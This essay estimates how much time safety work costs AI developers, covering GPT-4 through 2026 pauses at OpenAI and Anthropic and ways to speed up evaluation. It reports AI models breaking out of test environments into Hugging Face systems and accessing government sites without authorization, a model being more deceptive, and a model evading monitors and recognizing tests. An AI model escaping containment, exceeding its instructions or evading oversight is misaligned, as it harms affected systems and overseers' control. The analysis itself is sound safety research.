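According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its launch in March 2023. "Training" here probably means pretraining, because RLHF came afterwards. OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvements. People who quoted the card soon after launch gave eight months, so OpenAI seems to have revised the figure.

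OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August and eventually worked with more than 50. They attacked successive versions of the model, and staff used their findings to retrain it and improve the systems around it. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to grade its own refusals against written rules, and those grades became part of the reward in RL. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources. It found they couldn't, but it never had access to the version OpenAI launched.

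Some of this work clearly made GPT-4 safer. It responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. But GPT-4 also improved in ways that a company that cared only about sales would have wanted. It scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on an internal test of avoiding false statements, and people preferred its answers to those of an earlier GPT-3.5 model on 70% of prompts.

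The post *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months* therefore asks whether OpenAI had just counted the time that RLHF always takes, which its author guessed to be about 20% of development. RLHF probably does account for part of the interval. Even the expert testers found the raw model hard to use, so OpenAI couldn't have sold it in August. But a less careful company could have skipped the tests for self-copying and some of the work on refusals.

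OpenAI compared GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had minimal safety measures, with GPT-4-launch, which had all of them. In principle, the gap between a saleable GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch would be close to the true time-to-deployment tax, but the system card doesn't date GPT-4-early, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the gap. OpenAI also started some safety work before August, on unfinished versions of the model, and that work would have added nothing to the wait.

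OpenAI also worried that launching GPT-4 would push its competitors to hurry, which could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It gave this "acceleration risk" as one of its reasons for the six months of work before launch.

OpenAI then recruited forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, to predict how changes to the launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. These changes included the launch date, the publicity and the way OpenAI would sell access. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration.

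OpenAI responded to the prediction about publicity by saying that recent launches had taught it that keeping quiet has a limited effect when a product offers new abilities that are easy to use, presumably a reference to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not respond specifically to the prediction about timing. The card presents the launch as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment, but doesn't explain why that balance favoured March over September.

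The passage also omits numbers readers need to judge the decision, including how much acceleration the forecasters expected a delay to prevent and how confident they were. OpenAI described the method as experimental. The passage is good evidence that a leading developer cared enough about its influence on rivals to study it, but weak evidence that the influence was large.

The missing number matters because it changes the price of waiting. If a developer delays a launch by *d* months and rivals slow down by a fraction *r* of that time, the developer loses only

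*d* × (1 − *r*)

months relative to them. With a six-month delay and *r* = 1/3, it falls four months behind where it would have been, and its rivals' progress comes two months later. A company that cares only about its position would still count that as a loss. A company that wants everyone to have more time gets two months in return, and OpenAI said it was worried about everyone's pace. One piece of its analysis supports a value of *r* above zero, since it found that GPT-4's international impact would most likely come through higher demand for competing products in other countries. A later launch would have postponed some of that demand.

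In hindsight, OpenAI also had time to delay GPT-4. If it had released the model six months later and every rival had kept to the same dates, GPT-4's lead on Epoch AI's index would have shrunk from 352 days to about 170, still longer than any single model's since. OpenAI couldn't have known this in March 2023, and it would have given up half a year of sales.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had built on an older, weaker model, while it was holding back GPT-4. ChatGPT set off the race, undoing much of whatever the delay had achieved. A developer that wants to avoid racing therefore has to consider how widely people will use a product as well as how capable the underlying model is. The early release also helped OpenAI make GPT-4 more accurate, using answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as false.

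### One week for GPT-4o

By spring 2024, OpenAI had a formal procedure, the Preparedness Framework, for testing whether a new model could contribute to catastrophes such as biological attacks. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use it. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date and that testers compressed the evaluations into one week to meet it. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and three people familiar with the matter described pressure on the safety team to hurry.

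A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that one week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also did practice runs for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

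This was a sensible way to spend money to save time. Most of the preparation took place before the final model was ready, so it didn't delay the launch. With the fallback, OpenAI could also have held the event after a failed test, losing only some of the new model's improvements. That should reduce the temptation to explain away a bad result.

But rehearsal doesn't give people more time to think about a surprising result. The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results and advises the leadership, that it would have little time for analysis. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some audio and visual features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

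The single week covered only the Preparedness tests, not the outside red teaming that had begun in March. It is hard to tell from the published results how those tests went. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out on August 8, 87 days after the model's launch.

Anthropic had released Claude 3 two months before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and OpenAI no longer had the comfortable lead of a year earlier. However, the Washington Post's sources didn't attribute the fixed launch date to Claude.

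### From months to days

In April 2025, eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the Financial Times for *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that they now had days for evaluations that had once taken several months, according to TechBriefly's summary, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one current tester called the change reckless. The sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI. The model being tested was o3, which OpenAI launched later that month.

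Newspapers compared the few days that testers had to evaluate o3 with six months for GPT-4. This makes the fall in testing time look larger than it was, because GPT-4's six months included safety research and retraining. METR had three weeks with o3 but called even that relatively short, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had used only simple software to let the model act as an agent, and expected that more effort would bring out greater abilities.

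The complaints about what OpenAI left out of its testing are more serious than those about how many days the testing lasted. To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can fine-tune it on specialized data, as a determined attacker might. This takes custom datasets and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done this fine-tuning only for older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o but gave no results from fine-tuned versions of the newer models.

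Former staff also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions saved before training ends, instead of the released model. METR had likewise spent its week testing an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made evaluation faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that no rule required fine-tuning and that it followed best practices and documented them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

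The reply about automation is partly reasonable. A test that software can run and grade in a day shouldn't take a month, and GPT-4's testers had fewer such tools. But the reply doesn't address tests that OpenAI didn't run or problems that take people a long time to discover. Windows Central, citing the Financial Times, reported that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. A week of testing would have missed those unless better tools could have found them sooner.

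OpenAI could also correct a hosted model after launch, as it did that same month when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. At the time, it was preparing a model that it would not be able to correct after launch.

### The open-weight model of summer 2025

OpenAI hadn't released the weights of a language model since GPT-2. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, traced its decision to do so again to the success of DeepSeek's open models. After that success, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history". In spring 2025, he announced a new open-weight model and planned to release it by the end of June.

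Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model twice in 2025. In June he said that the research team had made unexpected progress that needed more time, as The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reported. OpenAI then set a date in mid-July, but on July 12 The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Altman wanted more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who led the research, said that a public release of the weights couldn't be undone. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5.

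The whole delay was about five weeks, the first two for capability and the last three for safety. Altman had given no new date in July and said he didn't know how long the tests would take, so reports of an indefinite delay were accurate at the time. The wait turned out to be about as long as METR's evaluation of o3.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains the extra care. Once people have the weights, the company can't add safeguards or cut off access, and attackers can train the model to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI imitated such an attacker. The researchers assumed the attacker had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

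They first used RL to reward the larger model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further on biology, with a web browser, and on hacking exercises. The Financial Times' sources had said that o1 and o3-mini lacked this kind of test. The resulting model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level, and did only slightly better in biology than existing open-weight models. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model didn't reach "High" in biology or hacking.

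Neither document dates the individual tests. SecureBio finished its analysis before Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking, both in July. OpenAI's own biology tests included both models, so OpenAI must have run at least some of those tests after SecureBio finished. The added weeks therefore probably included new comparisons with rivals' models.

OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much harm its model would add beyond that of models people could already download. By this measure, a model becomes safer to release whenever a competitor publishes a stronger one, even if its developer changes nothing. Anthropic had used a similar standard in 2022, when it delayed releasing Claude until the model was less far ahead of public ones. Developers that follow this rule can avoid advancing the frontier, but how long they wait depends on the least cautious company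 in the field.

Rivals used the time OpenAI spent on the delay. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, described Chinese companies as driving the open-source movement while OpenAI's users waited. The delay probably did OpenAI limited harm, because it still earned its money from closed models that were months ahead. The same five-week delay would have done more harm to a company whose only product was an open-weight model.

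### What the time was for

A late launch can be due to alignment work, misuse testing, product work or strategy, and in these cases the causes overlap.

| Case | Length | Reason the company gave | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022–23 | 6–12 months | Fear of starting a race | Safety research; probably some product work |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | about 7 months after training | Safety work, partly to avoid racing | Alignment training, misuse testing and product work |
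| GPT-4o, 2024 | no announced delay | None needed | One week of catastrophic-risk tests |
| Open-weight model, June 2025 | about 2 weeks | Unexpected research progress | Work on capability |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | about 3 weeks | More safety tests | Misuse testing |

Only the GPT-4 interval clearly includes a lot of alignment training. The tests on gpt-oss measured what attackers could make the model do after changing it, so a perfectly aligned model would have needed them too. It would be a mistake to count those three weeks as time spent on alignment, although the delay for OpenAI was the same either way.

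The delay in releasing Claude fits the usual meaning of a time-to-deployment tax even less. Amodei would have had the same reason to wait if the model had been finished and well-behaved in August 2022. A better alignment method wouldn't have shortened that part of the delay, though an agreement with OpenAI might have.

None of the companies blamed a shortage of chips. They may still have had one, since serving a new model to the public takes processors that a developer could also use for research. A company waiting for chips can run more safety tests without delaying its launch further. If it mentions only the tests when explaining the delay, outsiders will overestimate how much time safety takes.

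### Delays that nobody announced

These cases can't show how often developers delay launches or how long they usually wait, because outsiders learn about only some of the decisions. A company that never named a release date can postpone a model without announcing it. Without Anthropic's statement in March 2023, Claude's release four months after ChatGPT would have looked like the result of a small company working more slowly. Outsiders may now be mistaking some safety delays at Google, Meta or xAI for slow development.

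Companies have a reason to publicize delays that make them seem responsible, and unhappy employees have a reason to tell reporters about tests that seemed rushed. Neither group has much to report about a launch with enough testing and no argument over the date, so the public record overrepresents admirable delays and alarming shortcuts. All the cases here also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more about safety than many of their competitors do.

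Launches that nobody thought of delaying are harder still to find, because a developer that never asks whether a model needs another month leaves no postponed date, overruled employee or document. An average of known delays would omit these launches, whose delay was zero, and make caution look more common than it is. Counting delays can also understate caution, because a developer that starts testing early or leaves several spare weeks in its schedule can do a great deal of safety work without postponing anything.

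Rejected delays would be the most useful evidence because they show how much delay a developer considered too much. The only clear example from these years is the extra six months that OpenAI's forecasters considered for GPT-4. OpenAI has not published how large the predicted benefit was or why it launched without the delay.

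## What did the pauses and withheld models of 2026 cost in time?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several delays while they were still going on. Some of these delays stopped training and experiments as well as launches. The cases from 2022 to 2025 were all release delays, so these are the first dated research delays at a leading developer.

Most of the lost time went into security. OpenAI was trying to keep models from breaking out of its test environments, and both companies were trying to keep customers from using their models to hack other people's systems. A better alignment method would help prevent breakouts but do much less to prevent hacking by customers.

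### A restricted model and a staggered one

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could secure their software, and kept it from everyone else because of its hacking ability. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, calling the June release "deliberately more conservative".

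The public therefore waited roughly six to ten weeks, depending on when in April the count begins. Anthropic delayed the release because it needed time for safeguards against misuse. A perfectly aligned model would have needed those safeguards too, as with the tests on gpt-oss. Anthropic's researchers had the model throughout, so the company probably lost sales but little research.

In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) reported on June 26 that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer. It isn't clear how long ordinary customers waited as a result.

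### OpenAI's summer

In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security test got out of their restricted environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could restart. Some needed changes before they could restart.

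OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the models it meant to release. During the pause, engineers strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended the company's monitoring to more jobs. OpenAI described this pause in the past tense on August 18, so it probably began by August 4.

OpenAI didn't conclude until the night of August 6 that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. If the pause had already started by then, the break-in at Hugging Face must have been the original reason for it, although OpenAI later cited both.

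The finding about Astra led to further holds. On August 7, OpenAI announced more testing of its safeguards and stopped all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). That week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

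On August 18, OpenAI added that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It wanted to do smaller training runs and evaluations first, to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. A significant number of other jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. The model first went to a limited set of organizations in a vetted access program. Business and Pro customers began to get it a day later, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026).

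The launch came 27 days after the August 7 announcement. OpenAI hadn't published a launch date before then, so nobody outside the company knows how many of those days it would have spent finishing the model anyway. The August 7 decision can't have delayed the launch by more than 27 days, though the earlier RL pause may also have delayed Astra.

The large RL run on hold was probably for a model after Astra. Astra came out only 16 days after OpenAI said the run was still on hold, which is very little time for OpenAI's largest RL run and the tests that would have to follow. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced when the run started. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October that RL on the company's most advanced models had resumed, which may include this run. If the run was on hold until the beginning of October, the delay was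 at least 44 days.

### A second stop and a skipped release

OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This time it halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It set no end date beforehand and said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

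*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarized OpenAI's account of its response. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A faster stop limits the damage, but it wouldn't have saved much of the 11 days OpenAI then spent finding the cause and blocking such access in two independent layers.

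News reports at the time gave a somewhat different reason for the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* and the Associated Press linked it to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. Both accounts may be right, since OpenAI disclosed several incidents around the same time.

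OpenAI also said in the October announcement that it had resumed internal use of its most advanced models, so staff must have lost access to at least some of them for part of this period. That loss could delay development more than a late launch would.

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

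It isn't clear whether withholding GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI's product or only removed one release. If GPT-6.2 is a repaired GPT-6.1, the repair moved the launch from October to November, a delay of about a month, though it could be anything from a day to two months. If OpenAI had always planned to release GPT-6.2 in November, it lost a month or so of selling a slightly better model, and no later release was delayed.

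### How much of the time was due to alignment?

The table sorts the delays by what they held up and by what the developer needed the time for.

| Delay | Kind | Main cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class model kept from the public, April to June 9 | Release | Misuse safeguards | About 6–10 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 staggered, June | Release | Misuse safeguards, at the government's request | Unclear |
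| Research jobs stopped after the July break-in | Research | Security of the test environment | Varied by job |
| RL pause on models meant for release, by early August | Research, perhaps also release | Security of the test environment, and monitoring | 2 weeks |
| Astra work that fell short of the new controls, from August 7 | Research | Security of the test environment | Varied by job |
| GPT-6 Astra launch, August 7 to September 3 | Release | Misuse safeguards and security | At most 27 days |
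| Largest planned RL run | Research | Evidence of alignment, and safeguards | Start date not announced |
| Training and evaluation pause, September 20 to October 1 | Research | Security of the test environment | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Release | Alignment of the model | About a month, until GPT-6.2 |

These lengths can't be added because the RL pause overlapped with the restrictions on other research jobs, and OpenAI made the decision about GPT-6.1 while training was already stopped.

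The two research pauses with known lengths total 25 days. The 11-day pause in September was about cutting off the internet, so none of it belongs to an alignment method. OpenAI used part of the 14-day pause in August to extend its monitoring, which looks for signs that a model is misbehaving, and someone could fairly count that among the checks an alignment method requires. Alignment therefore accounts for between zero and 14 of the 25 days. I'd put the figure towards the lower end, because most of the work OpenAI described was on the environments.

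Among the release delays, only GPT-6.1's was clearly due to the model's alignment. Astra's delay is a mixed case. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said the company had taken a lot of care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI would probably have done much of that training without the August announcement, since an agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product.

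The held RL run could easily be the largest alignment-related delay of the year. OpenAI said it was waiting partly for evidence of alignment, and a hold of 44 days would be longer than the two dated pauses combined. But it's impossible to say how much the hold adds to the total without knowing when it began and how much of it was due to alignment.

A reasonable objection to this sorting is that a well-aligned model wouldn't have tried to get out in the first place. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI doesn't think alignment alone can yet be relied on to prevent harm during research, so the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage. The 25-day pause then happened partly because there was no better alignment method. I think this is right, but it makes alignment work look more worthwhile, since a method that took an extra week and prevented one such pause would have saved time overall.

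The security delays still matter in a race, since a rival that doesn't isolate its models avoids them, at least until something goes wrong. But they aren't much use for comparing alignment methods, because any model with Astra's abilities would have needed the same secure environments whatever method its developer used to train it.

A company that cared only about itself would also have had to do some of the work. The July incident compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, including a service that its research depended on, and no developer can run experiments for long on systems that its models keep breaking into.

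How long a developer pauses depends heavily on its own standard. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to real systems during testing, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. On August 14, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Similar incidents led to a two-week RL pause at OpenAI and, in August, no pause at Anthropic. Anthropic may have had better safeguards or accepted more risk, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

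OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. It called the decline in monitorability serious but released the model anyway, promising to keep working on the problem. The 27 days before the launch therefore reflect OpenAI's own standard, and a stricter developer would have taken longer.

### What OpenAI said about the cost

OpenAI's statement of August 18 mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". The sentence is about the security standards for research environments and the engineering needed to meet them, not safety work in general. OpenAI didn't give a figure in days or dollars.

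In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases, but again gave no estimate of how much. OpenAI has reasons to emphasize these delays and reasons to play them down to investors and customers, so I wouldn't adjust its statements in either direction.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new secure environments first, so these could restart while other jobs waited. Work on new capabilities so probably lost more time than alignment research did. OpenAI also told reporters that it was increasing the compute it uses to understand how its models reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

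At the 15-fold annual growth used earlier, a complete standstill of 25 days would mean missing about a 20% increase in effective compute. OpenAI's research never stopped completely, so it fell behind by less than that.

Whether the delays grow over time depends on how much of the work has to be repeated. OpenAI can use its new isolated environments for many later models, so the time it took to build them is mostly a one-off delay, though it will have to keep testing them as its models get better at finding ways out. The company also now requires two safety reviews for every model, one before it moves from research to staff use and another before it is released to the public.

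OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. If the documentation delayed each run by a week, the developer would lose 28 days over four runs, more than both of the dated pauses. Staff may be able to avoid most of that delay by writing the documents during the previous run. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, so there is no record yet of how long they take.

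### Did rivals get ahead?

OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates in the week Astra came out. On Epoch AI's index in June, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were only about a week apart, so a delay of up to 27 days could have changed which company led during August.

It doesn't seem to have lasted. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that, at the launch, OpenAI claimed its Astra model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. But in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found the two companies' newer models roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index, although Anthropic's did better on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work.

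After two research pauses and a skipped release, OpenAI was still about level with its closest rival on benchmarks. This is some evidence that it didn't lose much time, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 processors, and OpenAI must have done much of that work before the pauses. Any effect of holding the next big RL run would appear in the models that depend on it, and those may not be out yet. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been clearly ahead in November if it had never paused.

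Pausing may also have saved some time by keeping researchers from leaving, since replacing experienced ones can easily take longer than two weeks. OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff by August, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. That is one outsider's judgement, and the pause may have made researchers who wanted to go faster more inclined to leave.

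In September, OpenAI also ruled out going public in 2026 because of safety concerns, which could give Anthropic more room for its own stock market debut, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026). A company that sells shares earlier can buy more chips earlier, so a postponed listing might eventually delay research too. Nobody has estimated how much, and the listing also depended on the markets.

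### A billion dollars a week?

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. Annualized revenue is the current rate of sales extended over a year, so this is about $0.96 billion a week, though a week of delay would not necessarily cost OpenAI that much.

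Delaying Astra cost OpenAI only the additional revenue that the model would have brought in. In August 2026, customers were still paying for OpenAI's existing models, and most would have kept paying whether Astra came out that month or the next. Leike's example of a million dollars for every day of delay compared selling a model with selling nothing, so it would apply only if OpenAI had nothing else to sell.

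If a launch raises annual revenue by Δ*R*, and a delay of *d* days simply moves that increase to a later date, the lost revenue is

Δ*R* × *d*/365

If Astra would have added $10 billion a year in revenue and the delay lasted the full 27 days, the loss is $10 billion × 27/365, or about $0.74 billion. The same calculation for all of OpenAI's revenue gives $3.7 billion, five times as much. The $10 billion is my assumption, and the real increase could be well above or below it.

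The formula also assumes that customers wait, but if some switch to a competitor and stay there, the loss continues after the launch. If customers worth 1% of OpenAI's revenue left, the company would lose $0.5 billion a year, and within a year and a half that would exceed the cost of the delay itself. This is the strongest commercial reason to avoid even a short delay, and it applies mainly when a rival is selling a clearly better model at the time.

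However, OpenAI couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that on September 11, about a week after Astra's launch, the company temporarily stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan to save computing capacity for existing ones. An earlier launch might mostly have brought the shortage forward, and a company short of chips loses less revenue to a delay than demand for its product would suggest.

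The sign-up freeze is also one of several possible explanations for the flat revenue in October and November. Another is that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, so it had no new flagship model to sell between Astra and GPT-6.2. Competitors' September launches could have drawn customers away, and reports of misbehaving agents could have put off businesses. Growth may also have slowed for unrelated reasons.

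Astra had been on sale for almost four weeks by the end of September, so its late launch can't directly explain why revenue stayed flat after that. The September pause stopped training, which affects sales only when a later model comes out late or worse than it would have been. Of all the delays, the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 fits the flat period best, but it coincided with too many other changes for two months of revenue totals to show whether it was the cause. OpenAI could learn more by comparing customers who were waiting for a new model with customers whose purchases didn't depend on one.

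## Can the added time be shortened, or repaid later?

People spend much of the time that alignment adds reading a model's answers, designing tests and deciding what the results mean. A developer can hand some of this work to AI systems, start it before training ends, or divide it among more people. The developer may also recover some of the time later if careful work prevents repairs or produces a model that customers want more.

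### Letting a model judge the answers

In RLHF, a developer has to wait for people to compare answers each time the model changes much. In December 2022, Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model does part of the comparing. Researchers write a short list of principles in ordinary language. The model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and the researchers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. A model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its choices replace human comparisons about harmfulness. In the original work, people still compared answers for helpfulness.

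Suppose a developer needs four rounds of feedback and each takes people three weeks, for a total of 84 days. If an AI judge finishes a round in a day, the total falls to four days. If staff also spend two days per round reading a sample of the judge's decisions, it rises to 12. Those 12 days are a seventh of the original time, but the staff's reading takes up two thirds of them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company was training ChatGPT's models at the time. OpenAI fine-tuned them on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", then ran RL with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. OpenAI didn't say how many of the ideal answers came from models, so outsiders can't work out how many weeks the model-written answers saved.

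An AI judge has biases. If it slightly favors confident answers, RL will produce more of them, and another 100,000 judgements from the same judge won't correct the error. People can catch this by reading a sample, but only on tasks where they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Tests that run without people

An automated audit uses one AI system to test another. The auditor invents situations, plays the user, reads the resulting conversations and passes the suspicious ones to a person. Many copies can work at once, so a developer with enough processors can run thousands of conversations in about the time the longest one takes.

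Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports two results that bear on how much time this could save, though neither is an audit of a model's behaviour. In one, published in April 2026, Claude-based agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed and ran their own experiments and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of compute. Ten agents sharing those hours equally would have needed a little over three days.

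The agents did nearly all the experimental work, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so people still had to find out whether it held elsewhere.

The other result comes from software, where a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before engineers merge them. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, it caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because engineers had missed them all. But the reviewer missed the rest, and Anthropic didn't report how many harmless changes it would have flagged.

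More automated runs don't help when the test itself is poor, as Apollo found when GPT-6 Astra often recognized that it was being tested.

### Starting early and adding people

Some preparation doesn't require the finished model, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers do it before the final training run. A developer would decide how much risk it accepts, work out step by step how a model could cause harm, and choose the test scores that would call for stronger safeguards. It would also use scaling laws (the regular relationship between a model's training compute and its performance) to predict which safeguards the model will need. Only the measurements and the open-ended red teaming would then have to happen during training and before release.

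OpenAI did something similar with the testing itself when it gave outside red teamers early versions of GPT-4o. Such work is wasted if the final model differs enough. For example, a six-week evaluation that begins four weeks before training ends should delay the release by two weeks. If testers then have to repeat three weeks of it on the final model, the delay grows to five weeks, only one week less than if they had started after training ended.

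Plans can also miss a kind of risk. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, a model's ability to take in a lot of text at once. A developer might have planned only for dangerous knowledge that a model picks up in training, but a model with long context can get that knowledge from documents a user supplies. The developer would have to revise its analysis late in the process and, under the proposal from Campos and colleagues, stop development if its safeguards fell short of the required level.

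Adding reviewers shortens only the part of a review that can be divided among them. Suppose a model requires ten days of reading, followed by three days in which the reviewers compare notes and decide. One reviewer would need 13 days, two would need eight, five would need five, and ten would need four, so going from five reviewers to ten saves one day. OpenAI used large groups of outside experts for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but nobody can tell how many days the additional people saved without a comparable launch that used fewer experts.

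A larger group may also catch more flaws if its members notice different things. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of missing a flaw, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time, but if they always miss the same flaws, that chance stays at 50%.

Reviewers can avoid delaying a decision by working after it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. The review found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey. It came about three months after the report, too late to delay Anthropic's conclusion or to improve it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), Anthropic has since committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, which should let them start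 sooner.

### Checking the checker

The main objection to automation is that a developer has to find out whether an AI judge or auditor does its job well. People save no time if they verify every decision, and they can miss rare errors if they verify only a sample. Suppose a judge makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 decisions. Someone who reads 300 decisions has about a 74% chance of not seeing one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, people have to read about 3,000 decisions, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each.

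A developer can split those hours among many readers and reuse the result until the judge or the kind of task changes. The objection is therefore weak if a judge stays in use for years and much stronger if models change every few months.

Monitoring creates a similar load. ABC News reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026. If each agent set off one false alarm a month and a person needed ten minutes to dismiss each alarm, Anthropic would need about 30 people doing this full time.

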